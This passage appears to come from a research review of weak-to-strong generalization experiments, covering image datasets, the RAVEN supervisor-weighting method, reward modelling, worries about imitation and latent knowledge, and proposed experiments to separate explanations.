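Camelyon17 is the best image evidence that separable features are not enough for a large weak-to-strong gain. Its two classes are almost perfectly separable in DINO's features, and a third of AlexNet's labels are wrong. If those errors were random, the two-cloud formula with 10,000 images would give a student accuracy of about 97%. The actual student barely improved on AlexNet, so it must have learned most of AlexNet's mistakes. One possible cause is staining, since it differs between hospitals and DINO's features may well record it. Jeon and colleagues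 don't report how often the image students repeat their supervisors' errors, which would test whether this student learned AlexNet's mistakes.

The iWildCam ceiling, 94.8% with DINO ViT-B/8, is less certain. DINOv3, a much better backbone, scored only 67.1% in the probes of Odonnat and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the split. Jeon and colleagues divided the photographs from the new cameras at random, so the same cameras supplied both training and test images. Automatic cameras often take several pictures of one animal, and a probe trained on true labels can benefit from seeing near-copies of the test images. The species may therefore be less separable than the ceiling implies, which would make the PGR too low.

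Students also fell below their supervisors on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The 11 failures out of 19 corruptions mentioned earlier come from averaging two versions of the experiment with a DINO ResNet-50 student. There were 6 failures with the original AlexNet as supervisor and 14 with AlexNets whose final layer had been retrained. Most of the losses were small, and the largest came from glass blur, with PGRs of −9.0% and −7.8%. In the version with the original AlexNet, the supervisor had 42.7% accuracy under brightness changes, and the student recovered 40% of the gap to the ceiling. Under impulse noise, AlexNet had 4.2% accuracy and the student did slightly worse, although the ceiling was still 37.1%.

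RAVEN uses several AlexNets trained from different random starting points and learns which ones to trust. The student's target for an image is a weighted average of their predictions:

$$L = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_i \theta_i f_{w_i}(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

Training alternates between updating the student's classifier and updating the weights $\theta_i$. When the student is held fixed, lowering the loss shifts weight to the supervisor that agrees with the student most. Early in training, this could give more weight to any supervisor that happens to resemble a poor student, so RAVEN starts with equal weights and only the images on which all supervisors agree.

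The average PGR over the three shifted datasets rose from 1.8% to 16.1%, while an equally weighted average of supervisors reached 10.4%. The 55% improvement that Jeon and colleagues report is the relative difference between 16.1% and 10.4%, or 5.7 points of PGR. RAVEN students remained 24 to 42 points below their ceilings.

Much of RAVEN's gain seems to come from finding the best supervisor. A student trained only on the best AlexNet, which Jeon and colleagues identified with true labels, averaged 51.7% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for RAVEN. PGR for RAVEN is measured from the supervisors' average accuracy. On iWildCam, the AlexNets' accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the best of three would typically be about 5.6 points above their average. The student's 9-point gain over the average would then be a gain of only about 3 points over the best supervisor. RAVEN also can't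 correct a mistake that all the supervisors share, because the images they agree on will include it.

Methods that encourage the student to rely on its own predictions helped little. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues raised the average PGR on the shifted datasets from 1.8% to only 2.8%. If a student has already learned the supervisor's mistakes, making it more confident can reinforce them.

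### Judging chatbot replies

The nearest evidence from Burns and colleagues on less salient concepts comes from a language task, reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. The supervisors trained on half of a set of human comparisons and labelled the other half for larger student models.

Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student and supervisor were close in size. On ordinary language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of its gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. Results on chess puzzles, in which the model had to predict the best move, fell between these. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size.

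Making the task more salient through the extra training on the text of the replies, described earlier, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling models the same training, so the increase can't be due only to an unfair comparison. PGR reached 30% to 40% when they also stopped training at the best point according to the true labels, which is cheating.

The result fits the idea that reward modelling is hard because the model represents human preferences weakly, but doesn't prove it. Some replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have shown the student what good replies look like. The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, as on the other language tasks, so weak representation may not be the only cause. Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward modelling and the other language tasks among their open questions.

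### Latent knowledge and easy imitation

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results might be too optimistic about future models, pretraining leakage (discussed earlier) and imitation. Models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would answer, mistakes included, so a model supervised by people could learn to give that answer instead of the correct one. Burns and colleagues did not use students pretrained to imitate smaller models. They expect that, of two students equally good at the task, the better imitator will gain less.

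The DINO experiment is meant to answer the leakage worry. It shows that a supervisor can bring out a concept for which the student never saw a label. But "latent" here only means unlabelled. ImageNet classes are so prominent in DINO's features that even a nearest-neighbour classifier separates them well. Cell treatments are also latent in DINOv3 in this sense, but almost nothing about them can be recovered from its features. The experiment does not show whether a superhuman ability would be more like the ImageNet classes or the cell treatments.

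The DINO experiment doesn't address the imitation worry. Nothing in DINO's pretraining taught it to predict AlexNet's answers, so its features are likely to be bad at reproducing many of AlexNet's mistakes. A language model, however, has read billions of human judgements, so its features are likely to be good at reproducing human supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested something closer to that situation when they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and PGR was almost zero.

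### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Regrouping ImageNet's 1,000 classes would show whether a concept must be salient as well as learnable. One could split the classes into two natural groups, such as living things and everything else, and then split them again at random, showing the student only the group labels. The random groups have no common theme, but a flat boundary can probably still partly separate them. In 768 dimensions, such a boundary exists for almost every way of dividing 1,000 points in general position into two groups, so it very likely exists for the class averages. Individual images scatter around those averages, so the ceiling would be lower than for the natural groups.

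The weak labels should be equally accurate in both cases. As with the synthetic labels of Burns and colleagues, one could start from the true groups and flip the labels of the same images in both cases, such as a random half of those that AlexNet misclassifies. Both sets of labels would then be 78.3% correct. If the students corrected most of these errors for the natural groups but few for the random groups, the gain would depend on how the features represent the concept, because the images and the errors are the same.

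A random regrouping changes both the ceiling and the strength of the concept. Researchers could vary strength alone by testing many label rules on the same images, including rules based on object counts, positions and backgrounds. For each rule, they would record the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels and the share of the features' variation along the probe's direction. Two rules with the same probe accuracy but very different shares would give students the same ceiling. If the student still gained much less on the rule with the smaller share, linear separability alone could not explain weak-to-strong gains.

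To test the imitation concern, one could continue training a copy of the DINO backbone to predict AlexNet's outputs on a separate set of images. If a probe trained on true labels scored the same on the original and the copy, the two would differ mainly in how easily they imitate AlexNet. Students built from each would then be trained on the same AlexNet labels. A much smaller gain for the copy would be the first direct evidence in image classification that a model whose features separate the classes can still learn its supervisor's mistakes because it has learned to predict them.
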